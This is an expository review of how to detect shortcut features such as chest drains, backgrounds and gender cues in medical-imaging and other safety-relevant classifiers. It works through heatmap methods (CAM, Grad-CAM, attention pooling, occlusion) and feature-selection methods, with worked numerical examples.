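# Finding shortcut features in safety-relevant classifiers with weak supervision

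## Shortcuts, weak labels and what a detection method must show

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. A diagnostic classifier labels chest radiographs "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung"; a toxicity filter labels online comments abusive or acceptable. Developers usually collect examples labeled with the right answer and use a training procedure to adjust a neural network until its outputs match those labels, rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. The network can learn any pattern that leads to the right answer, even one unrelated to what the developers meant by the categories.

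Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is the standard example of a shortcut. Radiologists recognise it by the visible edge of the lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that also shows up on the radiograph. Hospital archives hold many images of patients already being treated, so a classifier can get most cases right by detecting the tube. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a drain in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in one test set. They measured a model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random diseased image above a random disease-free one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Untreated pneumothorax can kill, while treated pneumothorax is usually benign, so the model performed worse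 on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

A *feature* is any property of an input that a classifier could use, whether people can name it (a tube, a colour) or it exists only as a pattern of numbers inside the network. The network's inner layers turn each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and a final layer computes the output from that list. A *core feature* is part of what the label means, as the lung edge is for pneumothorax. A *shortcut feature*, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means, so it can stop predicting the label in other data. Shortcuts matter most in *safety-relevant classifiers*, whose errors can injure people or let harm through, such as diagnostic models, toxicity filters and intrusion detectors.

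The name "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which used it to connect failures that researchers had been studying separately. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use location, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved. Shape would also have solved the training task, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests on images with the same arrangement could not have shown which of these rules the network had learned.

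Current usage is close to theirs. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, apply the term to classifiers that exploit spurious correlations instead of diagnostic features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, makes a distinction worth adopting between a spurious correlation, which is in the data, and a shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A drain in the archive therefore makes a shortcut possible, but it is harder to determine whether a particular network uses it.

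### Why test accuracy hides a shortcut

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 chest radiographs, each from a different patient. Of these patients, 450 have both a collapsed lung and a drain, 450 have neither, 50 have a collapsed lung that hasn't been treated yet, and 50 have a drain for some other reason. One classifier responds only to the drain. Another looks for the lung edge and gets 85% right in each of the four groups.

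| Group | Radiographs | Drain-only classifier | Lung-edge classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 450 | 100% | 85% |
| No collapse, no drain | 450 | 100% | 85% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 50 | 0% | 85% |
| No collapse, drain | 50 | 0% | 85% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 85% |

A developer who chooses the classifier with the higher average score will choose the drain detector. A second test set from the same archive would support that choice, because it would contain the same proportions. But when the classifier is used in an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet, it will report no collapse for any patient.

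The problem shows up in *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group of examples that share the same label and shortcut value. For a classifier f, with label y and shortcut attribute a, this is the minimum over all pairs (y, a) of P(f(x) = y | y, a). The drain detector scores 0% and the lung-edge classifier scores 85%.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use groups of this kind in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs on artificial backgrounds in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy on it but 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which hair colour is correlated with gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The extreme in the toy table also occurs in practice. *SpurCon* (2026) reports that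 on ISIC 2020, a skin-lesion collection, the baseline classifier had a higher average accuracy than the paper's own method but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Worst-group accuracy has two weaknesses. The first is that it is noisy, because the groups that matter are small. A random sample of 100 radiographs from the toy archive would include about five untreated collapses, so a single image would move that group's accuracy by 20 points. The second, more serious weakness is that someone must define the groups first. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) defines the measure as the lowest accuracy across *pre-defined* subgroups. If the archive doesn't record which radiographs show drains, nobody can compute the group accuracies that would reveal the classifier's reliance on them.

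### Two senses of weak supervision

Filling in that column is expensive, and so is outlining the evidence in every image. This expense motivates weak supervision, which means training or auditing with labels less detailed than the question requires. The term covers two quite different ways to reduce labeling work, and Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* names both.

*Inexact* supervision uses coarse labels. For example, an image-level label records that a radiograph shows pneumothorax but not where. Zhou formalises this by treating the image as a bag of patches, which is positive if at least one patch is positive, without identifying which one. Some methods then try to recover the "key instance", the patch that made the bag positive. In an audit, the same idea yields a heatmap, which scores each image region by its contribution to the classifier's output. A heatmap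 that highlights a chest drain doesn't help find lesions, but it is useful to an auditor, who wants to know what the classifier uses.

*Incomplete* supervision means that only a few examples carry the label of interest. In shortcut work, this is usually the shortcut label. *SpurCon*, for instance, uses a few annotated examples to predict the spurious attribute for the training images, then uses the predictions to form groups. On Waterbirds, its performance largely levelled off after a few annotated samples.

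Researchers can also use shortcut labels to find features inside a network. They often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's internal activity with a few active units from a large dictionary. They hope that each unit corresponds to something a person can recognise. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied this method to short professional biographies, filtered so that, for example, the professors were men and the nurses women. The researchers trained a simple predictor of gender, used it to find the dictionary units that carried information about gender, set those units to zero and retrained the profession classifier.

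*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* compares eight earlier methods in three tiers of supervision. Methods in the first tier need a group label for every training example, those in the second need group labels only for a held-out validation set, and those in the third need none. Results from one tier are weak evidence about methods in another.

Image-level labels can help an auditor find where the evidence lies without any prior idea of what it is. A handful of shortcut annotations can help find which internal features carry a cue, but only if somebody has already thought to annotate that cue.

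### Four claims an audit must establish

Finding a region or a unit is still some way from finding a shortcut. An auditor has to establish four things, and each can be true while the next is false:

1. **Presence.** The cue occurs in the data and goes along with the label.
2. **Encoding.** The network's representation carries information about the cue.
3. **Reliance.** The output changes when the cue changes.
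4. **Spuriousness.** The cue is not part of what the label means.

Showing that a shortcut feature is present is mostly a matter of counting, though this can be laborious. CheXpert, a large public collection of chest radiographs, has no drain labels, so Kina and Petersen trained a drain detector on labels that other researchers had made for a subset. They then applied it to all the frontal images and discarded the uncertain cases. The detector's AUROC was 0.84 on a test set of 60 images, so even this step depends on an imperfect detector.

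It also helps to know where the correlation comes from. The Darmstadt survey separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time on water) from those that sampling creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. More careful collection can remove the signature, but more data of the same kind will not remove the correlation between waterbirds and water.

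It is easy to test whether a network encodes an attribute, and easy to over-interpret the result. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) froze networks that detect conditions on chest radiographs and trained a new output layer to predict the patient's age from the representation. For the network that detects effusion (fluid around the lungs), the average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 for a network trained directly on age. So the effusion network encoded some information about age, though it had not been trained to predict it.

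Measuring how well the networks encoded age could not show whether age affected their diagnoses. Brown and colleagues therefore also trained networks on two altered versions of the data, one balanced by age and one with an exaggerated age gap between sick and healthy patients. They then compared networks from both sets that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in the balanced group and by 47% in the group with the exaggerated gap.

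The opposite mismatch also occurs. Kina and Petersen's standard network was trained on data in which the presence of a drain mostly matched the presence of disease. On cases where the two didn't match, its AUROC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. Recalibrating its scores separately for patients with and without drains raised that to 0.73 without retraining the network. The scores already contained evidence of the disease, but the drain had outweighed it.

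Testing whether a classifier relies on a cue therefore means changing the cue and checking whether the output changes. *From What to How* (2025) examined a melanoma classifier and found that two of the most influential units in a sparse autoencoder responded to red or pink background colour, which suggested that the classifier might rely on it. Altering the red colouring in the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. This is good evidence that the colour was pushing the classifier towards "not melanoma".

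Heatmaps alone usually don't show that a classifier relies on a shortcut. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) describe the evidence from their heatmap comparisons as correlational. A heatmap can also be falsely reassuring. *Mask of truth* (2024) discusses the case of a model that attends to the correct region of an eye photograph but uses the wrong feature within it.

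### What "spurious" means, and who decides

No experiment on the network can establish the fourth claim. Red colouring in the surrounding skin is a poor reason to rule out melanoma, but colour within the lesion may be legitimate evidence. Age is harder to judge, because acne is more common in the young. Brown and colleagues treat the effect of such an attribute as the sum of a legitimate biological effect and a harmful shortcut effect. In their dermatology example, the network encoded age strongly and performed unevenly across ages, but varying how strongly it encoded age did not systematically change the unevenness, so they concluded that shortcut learning did not appear to be the cause.

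Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task as much as on the biology. The Darmstadt survey points out that if the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. Similarly, a drain would be a core feature for a classifier meant to count *treated* patients.

Researchers do not agree on a definition of spurious correlation. In statistics, it means a non-causal correlation, but Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal account. They grouped the other reasons for calling a correlation spurious into four overlapping frames: it fails to generalise (44% of papers), it is irrelevant to the task (36%), it is harmful (28%), or a human would not use it (18%). Formal definitions also conflict. Ye, Zheng and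 colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, say a spurious attribute must not predict the label, whereas the Darmstadt survey allows a perfectly correlated cue to be spurious.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the definition used. Online abuse targets minority groups, so words such as "gay" and "lesbian" are a stable predictor of toxicity, but a filter that uses them will flag innocent comments. The correlation might pass a test based only on generalisation, but it fails one based on relevance or harm. The causal definition doesn't help much with the chest drain either, because a collapsed lung causes both the visible edge and, through a doctor's decision, the tube. Defining a shortcut by what the label means handles both cases better, but it requires someone who knows what the label is for, such as a radiologist or a moderator with a written policy.

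### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

An auditor who already suspects the drain can test it by labeling some drains, comparing the groups and altering the cue. Without a suspected shortcut, the auditor has to come up with one first, and a search may find nothing only because it was poor.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find subgroups on which a model does poorly. Experts can list and label every subgroup they think matters, but this misses any they didn't think of. A person can look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how a radiologist on their team noticed that the missed pneumothoraces tended to lack drains. Or an algorithm can cluster the images by the model's representations and pick out clusters with unusually high error. On the chest radiographs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one. On a collection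 of bone and joint radiographs, the same procedure barely separated the subgroups.

After clustering, someone still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of methods that search for failing subsets, which identify the images at risk without showing which cue is responsible or where it appears. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) applied such methods to pneumothorax classifiers. The researchers identified the drain as the cue partly from the failing subsets and partly from earlier papers about drains, so it is hard to know how well they would have done with a cue nobody had written about.

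People cannot find some cues by inspection. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot reliably say which features reveal it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues train a separate model to predict the attribute and check whether the audited classifier weights the same regions. Their method doesn't require anyone to see the cue, but it needs records of the attribute.

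## Locating the evidence from image-level labels

An auditor with no particular shortcut in mind and no records of drains or patient attributes still has the classifier's training labels. Several families of methods use those labels to map where the evidence lies in an image. Computer-vision researchers built most of these methods to find objects without paying people to draw boxes, and auditors adopted them later. People still tend to score the maps by how well they find objects.

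### An image as a bag of patches

Researchers call the bag-of-patches view of an image multiple-instance learning. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, state it compactly. Each of the K patches has a hidden label yₖ, which is 1 if the patch shows the disease and 0 if it doesn't, and the image label is the maximum of these:

Y = maxₖ yₖ

The image label Y is much more informative when it is negative than when it is positive. For a radiograph cut into 100 patches, a negative label means that all 100 hidden patch labels are negative, while a positive label rules out only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, the one in which every patch is negative. A learner therefore has to find the important patches by looking for a kind of patch that appears in positive images but not in negative ones.

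Drain patches fit that description almost as well as lung-edge patches do. In the toy archive of 1,000 radiographs, 450 of the 500 positive images contain a drain, and so do 50 of the 500 negative ones. If every label is taken as correct, those 50 images prove that a drain does not make a patch positive. But practical learners tolerate some errors, because real labels contain mistakes. If a bright drain is easier to detect than a faint lung edge, a learner may rely on the drain despite the 50 errors. If no healthy patient in the archive had a drain, the labels would contain no evidence against this shortcut.

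### Choosing regions and visual words

In *Feature and Region Selection for Visual Learning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2014) asked which image regions and visual features the classifiers of their day used to tell classes apart.

Those classifiers were "bag-of-words" models. Software describes many small spots in each image by their local edge patterns, groups similar descriptions into a vocabulary of perhaps 1,000 "visual words", and reduces the image to a count of how often each word occurs. A support vector machine (SVM) then classifies images by these counts, using the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. The counts don't include the words' positions, so the classifier doesn't show where in the image its evidence was.

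To recover the regions, Zhao and colleagues first cut each image into small segments of similar appearance and counted the visual words in each segment separately. Write hᵢₖ for the counts in region k of image i, φ for the transformation that lets the SVM draw curved boundaries, and w and b for the SVM's parameters. Each region of a positive image also gets a latent weight sᵢₖ, "latent" because no annotator supplies it. Training has to satisfy these conditions, where the slack terms ξ allow violations at a price:

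- for each positive image: Σₖ sᵢₖ (w·φ(hᵢₖ)) + b ≥ 1 − ξᵢ
- for every region of each negative image: w·φ(hᵢₖ) + b ≤ −1 + ξᵢₖ
- for the weights of each positive image: sᵢₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ sᵢₖ = 1

The method selects regions because the total weight is fixed. Weight on a low-scoring region lowers the image's score, so most weights tend to end at zero and a few regions determine the score. The method treats negative images the same way as multiple-instance learning. For positive images, it scores the image by a weighted average instead of a maximum, which Zhao and colleagues considered more realistic because segmentation often breaks one object into several pieces.

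The weights and the SVM depend on each other, so the algorithm alternates between updating them. It starts with equal weights for all regions of an image and fits the SVM. It then computes how the SVM's objective would change with each weight, shifts the weights in the direction that improves the objective while keeping their sum at 1, and fits the SVM again. The problem is not convex, so the procedure can stop at a suboptimal solution.

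This method located objects about as well as its competitors. On 400 street photographs, half of them with a car, it matched the best earlier method when a correct detection required 50% overlap with the true box, and beat all of them at 40%. Zhao and colleagues thought the 50% threshold unfair because the method outputs free-form shapes, while the true locations were marked with boxes. On a set of YouTube videos, its average precision, a score whose maximum is 1, was 0.289, against 0.292 for the leading method. It did better on most vehicles and worse on most animals.

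The paper also selects visual words by giving each word k a weight pₖ ≥ 0. The weights must satisfy Σₖ aₖpₖ = 1, where aₖ measures how much the word's count varies among images of the same class, so weight on a word that varies a lot uses up more of the fixed total. This problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck in a poor solution. On the car photographs, the method kept 56 of 1,000 words and raised average precision from 0.959 to 0.988. Over the 20 object categories of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photograph collection, it kept 265 words on average, and average precision fell only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.373.

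Then they looked at the words it had kept. For cars, most of the words with the largest weights were patches of wheels and doors. But the word with the fourth-largest weight showed tree trunks and fences, because trees appeared more often in the photographs without cars. For cats and dogs, some of the top words were patches of carpet.

This is shortcut detection, although nobody used that name in 2014, and it needed no labels for trees or carpets. It also gives stronger evidence that the classifier relies on a feature than most later methods do, because the classifier's score is a sum of one term per selected word, so changing the tree count must change the score. The high precision on car photographs doesn't show that the classifier avoids the shortcut, since the test images presumably had the same surplus of trees. The method can't name the words, so a person has to look at the patches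 and recognise that they show trees.

### Class activation maps

Neural networks replaced the visual words with learned features, which for a while made it harder to locate the evidence for a label. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image in successive layers. Its last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, one for each *channel*, and each cell measures how strongly that channel's pattern is present in the corresponding part of the image. Older networks then fed all these numbers through several densely connected layers, after which there was no simple way to trace an output to a place in the image.

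Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that a simpler ending preserves the location. Let fₖ(x, y) be the activation of channel k at cell (x, y), and let Z be the number of cells. The ending has two steps. Global average pooling reduces each channel to its average:

Fₖ = (1/Z) Σₓᵧ fₖ(x, y)

A linear layer then multiplies each average by a learned weight for the class and adds up the results:

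S = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ

Both steps are only sums and multiplications, so their order doesn't matter. Substituting the first line into the second and adding over channels before averaging over cells gives

S = (1/Z) Σₓᵧ M(x, y), where M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

M is the class activation map (CAM). It has one number for each cell, and the average of those numbers equals the class score. Zhou and colleagues pool with a sum instead of an average, which changes only the scale, and they set the linear layer's constant term to zero. Enlarging the map to the size of the image produces a heatmap.

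For example, a pneumothorax classifier might have a last layer that is a 2 by 2 grid with two channels. One channel responds to the lung edge and has weight 1, and the other responds to a chest drain and has weight 3. In one radiograph, the lung edge activates its channel at strength 2 in the top left cell, and a drain activates the other channel at strength 2 in the bottom right cell.

| Cell | Lung-edge channel (weight 1) | Drain channel (weight 3) | Map |
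|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The output is 2, and the drain accounts for three quarters of it. Setting the drain channel to zero leaves a single 2 on the map and an output of 2/4 = 0.5. An auditor would not know in advance that the second channel responds to drains, but would see a hot spot at the bottom right, look at that part of the radiograph and find a tube.

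The arithmetic is exact, but it covers only the last layer. Each cell of that layer depends on a wide area of the image, so erasing the drain from the radiograph might also change the lung-edge cell. The output might then not fall to exactly 0.5. If the drain crossed the lung edge, both activations would sit in the same cell, the map would show a single 8, and nobody could tell which cue mattered.

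Auditors can easily overlook the comparison between classes. Suppose the "no collapse" score also gives the drain channel a weight of 3. The map for "collapsed lung" would still have a value of 6 at the drain, but the drain would not affect the decision because it would add 1.5 to both scores. An auditor should therefore map the difference between the two scores, which takes no extra work because the same swap of sums applies to it.

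Zhou and colleagues tested how well the maps locate objects in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They kept the area where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. Their best system, trained without boxes, failed to name and box the object within five guesses in 37.1% of test images. AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes, failed in 34.2%. GoogLeNet, the architecture their system was based on, failed in 26.7% when trained with boxes.

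Some of their maps show why the technique appeals to auditors. In a network that classifies human actions, the map for "brushing teeth" highlighted the toothbrush rather than the person. A toothbrush is a sensible cue for that action, but the map would have looked the same if the toothbrush had been a shortcut.

### Grad-CAM

A CAM needs a network that ends in average pooling and a single linear layer. Some popular architectures, such as ResNet, already do. For the others, Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two points. The retraining is a bigger problem for an auditor than the lost accuracy, because the map then describes a new network, not the one the hospital uses.

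Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) removed this requirement in *Grad-CAM*. The weight of a channel no longer comes from the final layer. It comes from the gradient, which measures how much the class score y would change if an activation changed slightly. For channel k, Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all cells, then combines the channels and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σₓᵧ ∂y/∂Aₖ(x, y)

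L(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(x, y))

Here Aₖ is the activation grid called fₖ above. In the 2 by 2 example, raising any drain cell by 1 raises the output by 3/4, so the drain channel's weight is 0.75 and the lung-edge channel's is 0.25. The map's values are 1.5 and 0.5, in the same proportions as before. Grad-CAM and CAM therefore agree up to scale for networks with the simple ending. For all other networks, the gradient describes only small changes around the given image, so the map no longer adds up to the score.

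To test how closely the maps follow the network, Selvaraju and colleagues covered parts of 2,510 images, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the changes with the heatmaps. Grad-CAM had the highest rank correlation, but at 0.254 it was weak. The correlation was 0.208 for CAM and lower still for one of the pixel-level methods.

Setting negative values to zero makes the maps tidier, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that it improved localisation, but it also hides every cue that counts against the class. The red skin colouring that pushed one melanoma classifier towards "not melanoma" would not appear on a Grad-CAM map for melanoma, and neither would the trees in Zhao and colleagues' car photographs. To see such cues, an auditor has to make a second map for the opposite class or reverse the sign of the gradients, which produces what Selvaraju and colleagues call a counterfactual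 explanation.

### Attention pooling for very large images

A digitised pathology slide can contain billions of pixels, far too many to pass through a network at once, and hospital records usually give one diagnosis for the whole slide. Developers cut the slide into patches, turn each patch into a vector hₖ, and must then combine thousands of vectors into one prediction. Taking the maximum matches the definition of multiple-instance learning but trains badly, because the gradients tend to vanish. A plain average dilutes the signal from a small tumour among thousands of healthy patches.

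Ilse and colleagues replaced both with a weighted average whose weights the network learns to compute:

z = Σₖ aₖhₖ, where aₖ = exp(w·tanh(Vhₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(w·tanh(Vhⱼ))

V and w are learned parameters, and a final classifier takes z as input. The weights aₖ are positive and sum to 1, like Zhao and colleagues' region weights. Zhao and colleagues fitted a separate set to each training image, while attention pooling uses one formula that also applies to new slides. Colouring each patch by its weight gives a heatmap with almost no extra computation.

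That heatmap shows attention weights, which Ilse and colleagues call only a proxy for patch scores, so it is not a reliable map of the evidence. With a linear final classifier, a patch contributes its weight *times* its own score. A patch with weight 0.9 and score 0.5 contributes 0.45, whereas a patch with weight 0.1 and score 8 contributes 0.8 but looks almost blank on the map. The weight also doesn't show the sign of the contribution, so a bright patch may be evidence for or against the tumour. When the later layers are non-linear, even the product is only approximate. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) makes the same objection, that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially to the prediction.

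Attention weights nevertheless find tumours well. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) compared several explanation methods on an attention-pooling classifier that separated slides with and without tumour almost perfectly (AUROC 0.972). On ten tumour slides, the attention weights picked out the tumour patches better than the paper's own method, which works by altering the input. The paper's method beat occlusion on all ten slides.

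### Covering up parts of the image

Occlusion is the most direct of these methods. An auditor covers one part of the image with a grey square, runs the classifier again, and records how far the output falls, then moves the square and repeats until every part of the image has been tested. The method doesn't require access to the network's internals, so auditors can use it on commercial products. Each value on the resulting map is a measured change in the classifier's output.

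Covering one part of an image at a time is slow. A 14 by 14 grid of positions takes 196 runs of the classifier for one photograph, and a pathology slide may need thousands. RISE, a variant that covers many random parts at once and averages the resulting scores, is also slow. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) add in their review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, that a blank square on a tissue slide doesn't look like anything a microscope produces, so the classifier may be reacting to the square itself.

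Covering patches one at a time can also miss repeated evidence. If a drain runs through five patches and any one of them is enough for the classifier, covering a single patch doesn't change the output, so the map doesn't mark the drain even though the classifier relies on it. Something like this may explain why, in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, removing single patches located tumours far worse than the paper's own search. It also took about 90 times as many runs. Covering the whole object at once avoids the problem, but only if the auditor already suspects that object.

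### Gradients at the level of pixels

Another family skips the coarse grid and computes a score for every pixel. The definitions of the first three below follow Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*

- Input gradients take the size of the change in the class score for a tiny change in each pixel.
- SmoothGrad averages the input gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added.
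- Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one, and multiply the total by the difference between the two.
- Guided backpropagation sends the gradient backwards through the network and drops it wherever the gradient or the unit's original input was negative.

These maps are sharp, but they may not show which parts of an image are relevant to a particular class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both. When they showed people such maps and asked which of two objects each one depicted, people answered correctly 44% of the time, no better than guessing. Multiplying each map by the corresponding Grad-CAM map raised accuracy to 61%.

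### What people still use, and what happens on transformers

Grad-CAM is ten years old and still dominates, at least in medical imaging, where reviewers have counted how often each method is used. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) covers 78 studies. CAM-family methods appeared in 48, attention rollout (explained below) in 14, and occlusion or a related feature-scoring method in eight. Only 22 studies measured whether the maps were faithful to the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found CAM-type maps in 21 of 32 studies and integrated gradients or plain input gradients in four. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method, and attention maps for nine. Heatmaps for pathology slides still usually come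 from attention pooling.

Grad-CAM is probably popular largely because it works on existing CNNs, needs one forward and one backward pass, and is already implemented in software libraries.

Grad-CAM is harder to apply to vision transformers. A transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each by a vector called a token, and mixes information among the tokens through many layers of attention. The standard version adds a "classification token" and computes the output from that token alone. Because there is no stack of feature maps, applying Grad-CAM requires deciding which layer to use, which of several internal quantities to treat as the activations, which gradients to average, and how to arrange the tokens back into a grid.

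*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers make these decisions. It covers 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for CNNs, and only 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work that had done so. For a single standard transformer, well over 100 different maps could reasonably be called Grad-CAM. Some of the maps Wall and colleagues drew for one photograph of a dog covered the dog, while others looked almost like the negative of those maps. If researchers report only that they used "Grad-CAM", readers can't reproduce their maps or rule out that they chose the most convincing version.

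Attention rollout avoids some of these choices by using the transformer's own attention weights. Each layer has a matrix A recording how much every token draws on every other. Rollout averages A with the identity matrix, to account for the part of each token that passes through unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_(L−1), starting from R₀ = I

The row for the classification token then shows how much each patch fed into it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, says rollout has an empirical motivation but no theoretical justification. The basic version also gives the same result for every class, so it can't separate evidence for a collapsed lung from evidence against it.

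Comparisons of rollout and Grad-CAM disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used a deletion test on a small transformer that classifies defects on silicon wafers. The test removes the pixels that a method's map ranks highest and measures how quickly the output falls, so lower scores are better. Rollout scored 0.221. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, slightly worse than a random ranking at 0.480.

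Nishankar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 13 methods on eight networks and 1,000 photographs. They measured the share of each map's heat that fell inside the object's outline. On the standard transformer, Grad-CAM scored highest of the six methods they measured this way, at 56%, close to its 58% on a CNN. On a newer design with a form of attention that needs less computation, it scored 27%, compared with 18% for a random map. They could compute rollout for only one of the seven transformers, because the others have no classification token. Rankings of the methods by a simpler localisation score had an average correlation of 0.35 across the eight networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Good performance on CNNs is therefore weak evidence that a method will work well on a transformer.

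### When the map lands on the background

In Nishankar and colleagues' tests, no method put more than 60% of its heat inside the object on any network. The maps may be poor, or they may be accurate and the networks may use the background. This percentage is the same in both cases, because it compares the map with the object's outline and not with what the network relies on.

For someone who wants to locate objects, heat on the background is an error whatever its cause. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) takes this view of tumour heatmaps and lists "less background leakage" among the advantages of its method. Zhao and colleagues also took this view in the half of their paper on regions, where they criticised rival methods for selecting scattered pieces of background. In the half on words, however, they treated the trees and carpets as a discovery about the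 classifier.

An auditor treats the same heat as a finding. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* uses heatmaps for this reason, because a model with high accuracy may rely on scanner artefacts, the border of the patient's body or the background. In the 2 by 2 example, a radiologist would outline the lung edge, but the map peaks on the drain. An object-finding benchmark would record a miss, even though the map correctly showed where most of the output came from.

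Selvaraju and colleagues carried out one of the early audits of this kind. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%. Most of the evidence for the shortcut came from the gender counts and the retraining, not the maps. Even the retraining isn't decisive, since more varied images may have helped for other reasons.

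The two purposes can also favour different methods. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compared Grad-CAM with attention rollout on a network that outlines foot ulcers and has both convolutional and transformer parts. Grad-CAM fitted the wound better, while attention rollout did better on a faithfulness test that removes and restores the highest-ranked pixels. The difference in faithfulness was small, but choosing by fit to the wound would have meant picking the less faithful map. For pneumothorax, the overview *xAI-CV* (2025) reports that attention-based maps reproduced the abnormal regions better than Grad-CAM and that physicians rated them higher. Neither result shows which map would have revealed reliance on a drain.

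Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's robustness by imperceptibly altering a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" practically zero. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat, which they counted as a strength. That is useful for finding cats, but the map hardly changed when the network's output changed completely, which is a bad property in a tool for learning what drives the output. An auditor who picks a heatmap method by its localisation score will favour maps that stay on the object. To score maps for auditing, researchers need a classifier whose real cue they already know, and the surest way to get one is to plant the cue themselves.

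## Selecting a few features from many

A heatmap shows where a classifier's evidence lies, but a person still has to work out which property of that region matters. The other family of methods starts from the features inside the network and tries to narrow them to a list short enough to check one by one. Zhao and colleagues reduced 1,000 visual words to 56 this way and found tree trunks among those that remained.

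### Why the last layer is hard to read

A network's last layer is hard to read because it has so many weights, even though each weight is just the exact effect of one feature on one class's score. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, feeds 2,048 features into that layer. When it sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, it has one weight per feature per class, or about two million in all.

The largest weights mostly don't describe the model, so an auditor who looks at only those could end up studying features that the model can do without. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) tested this in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 74.0% to 58.5% when it could use only the ten largest weights for each class, and to 55.2% when it could use everything except those ten. A language model that sorts sentences into positive and negative was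 91.5% accurate with all its features, 91.3% without the top five, and 53.1% with only the top five (guessing gives about 50%).

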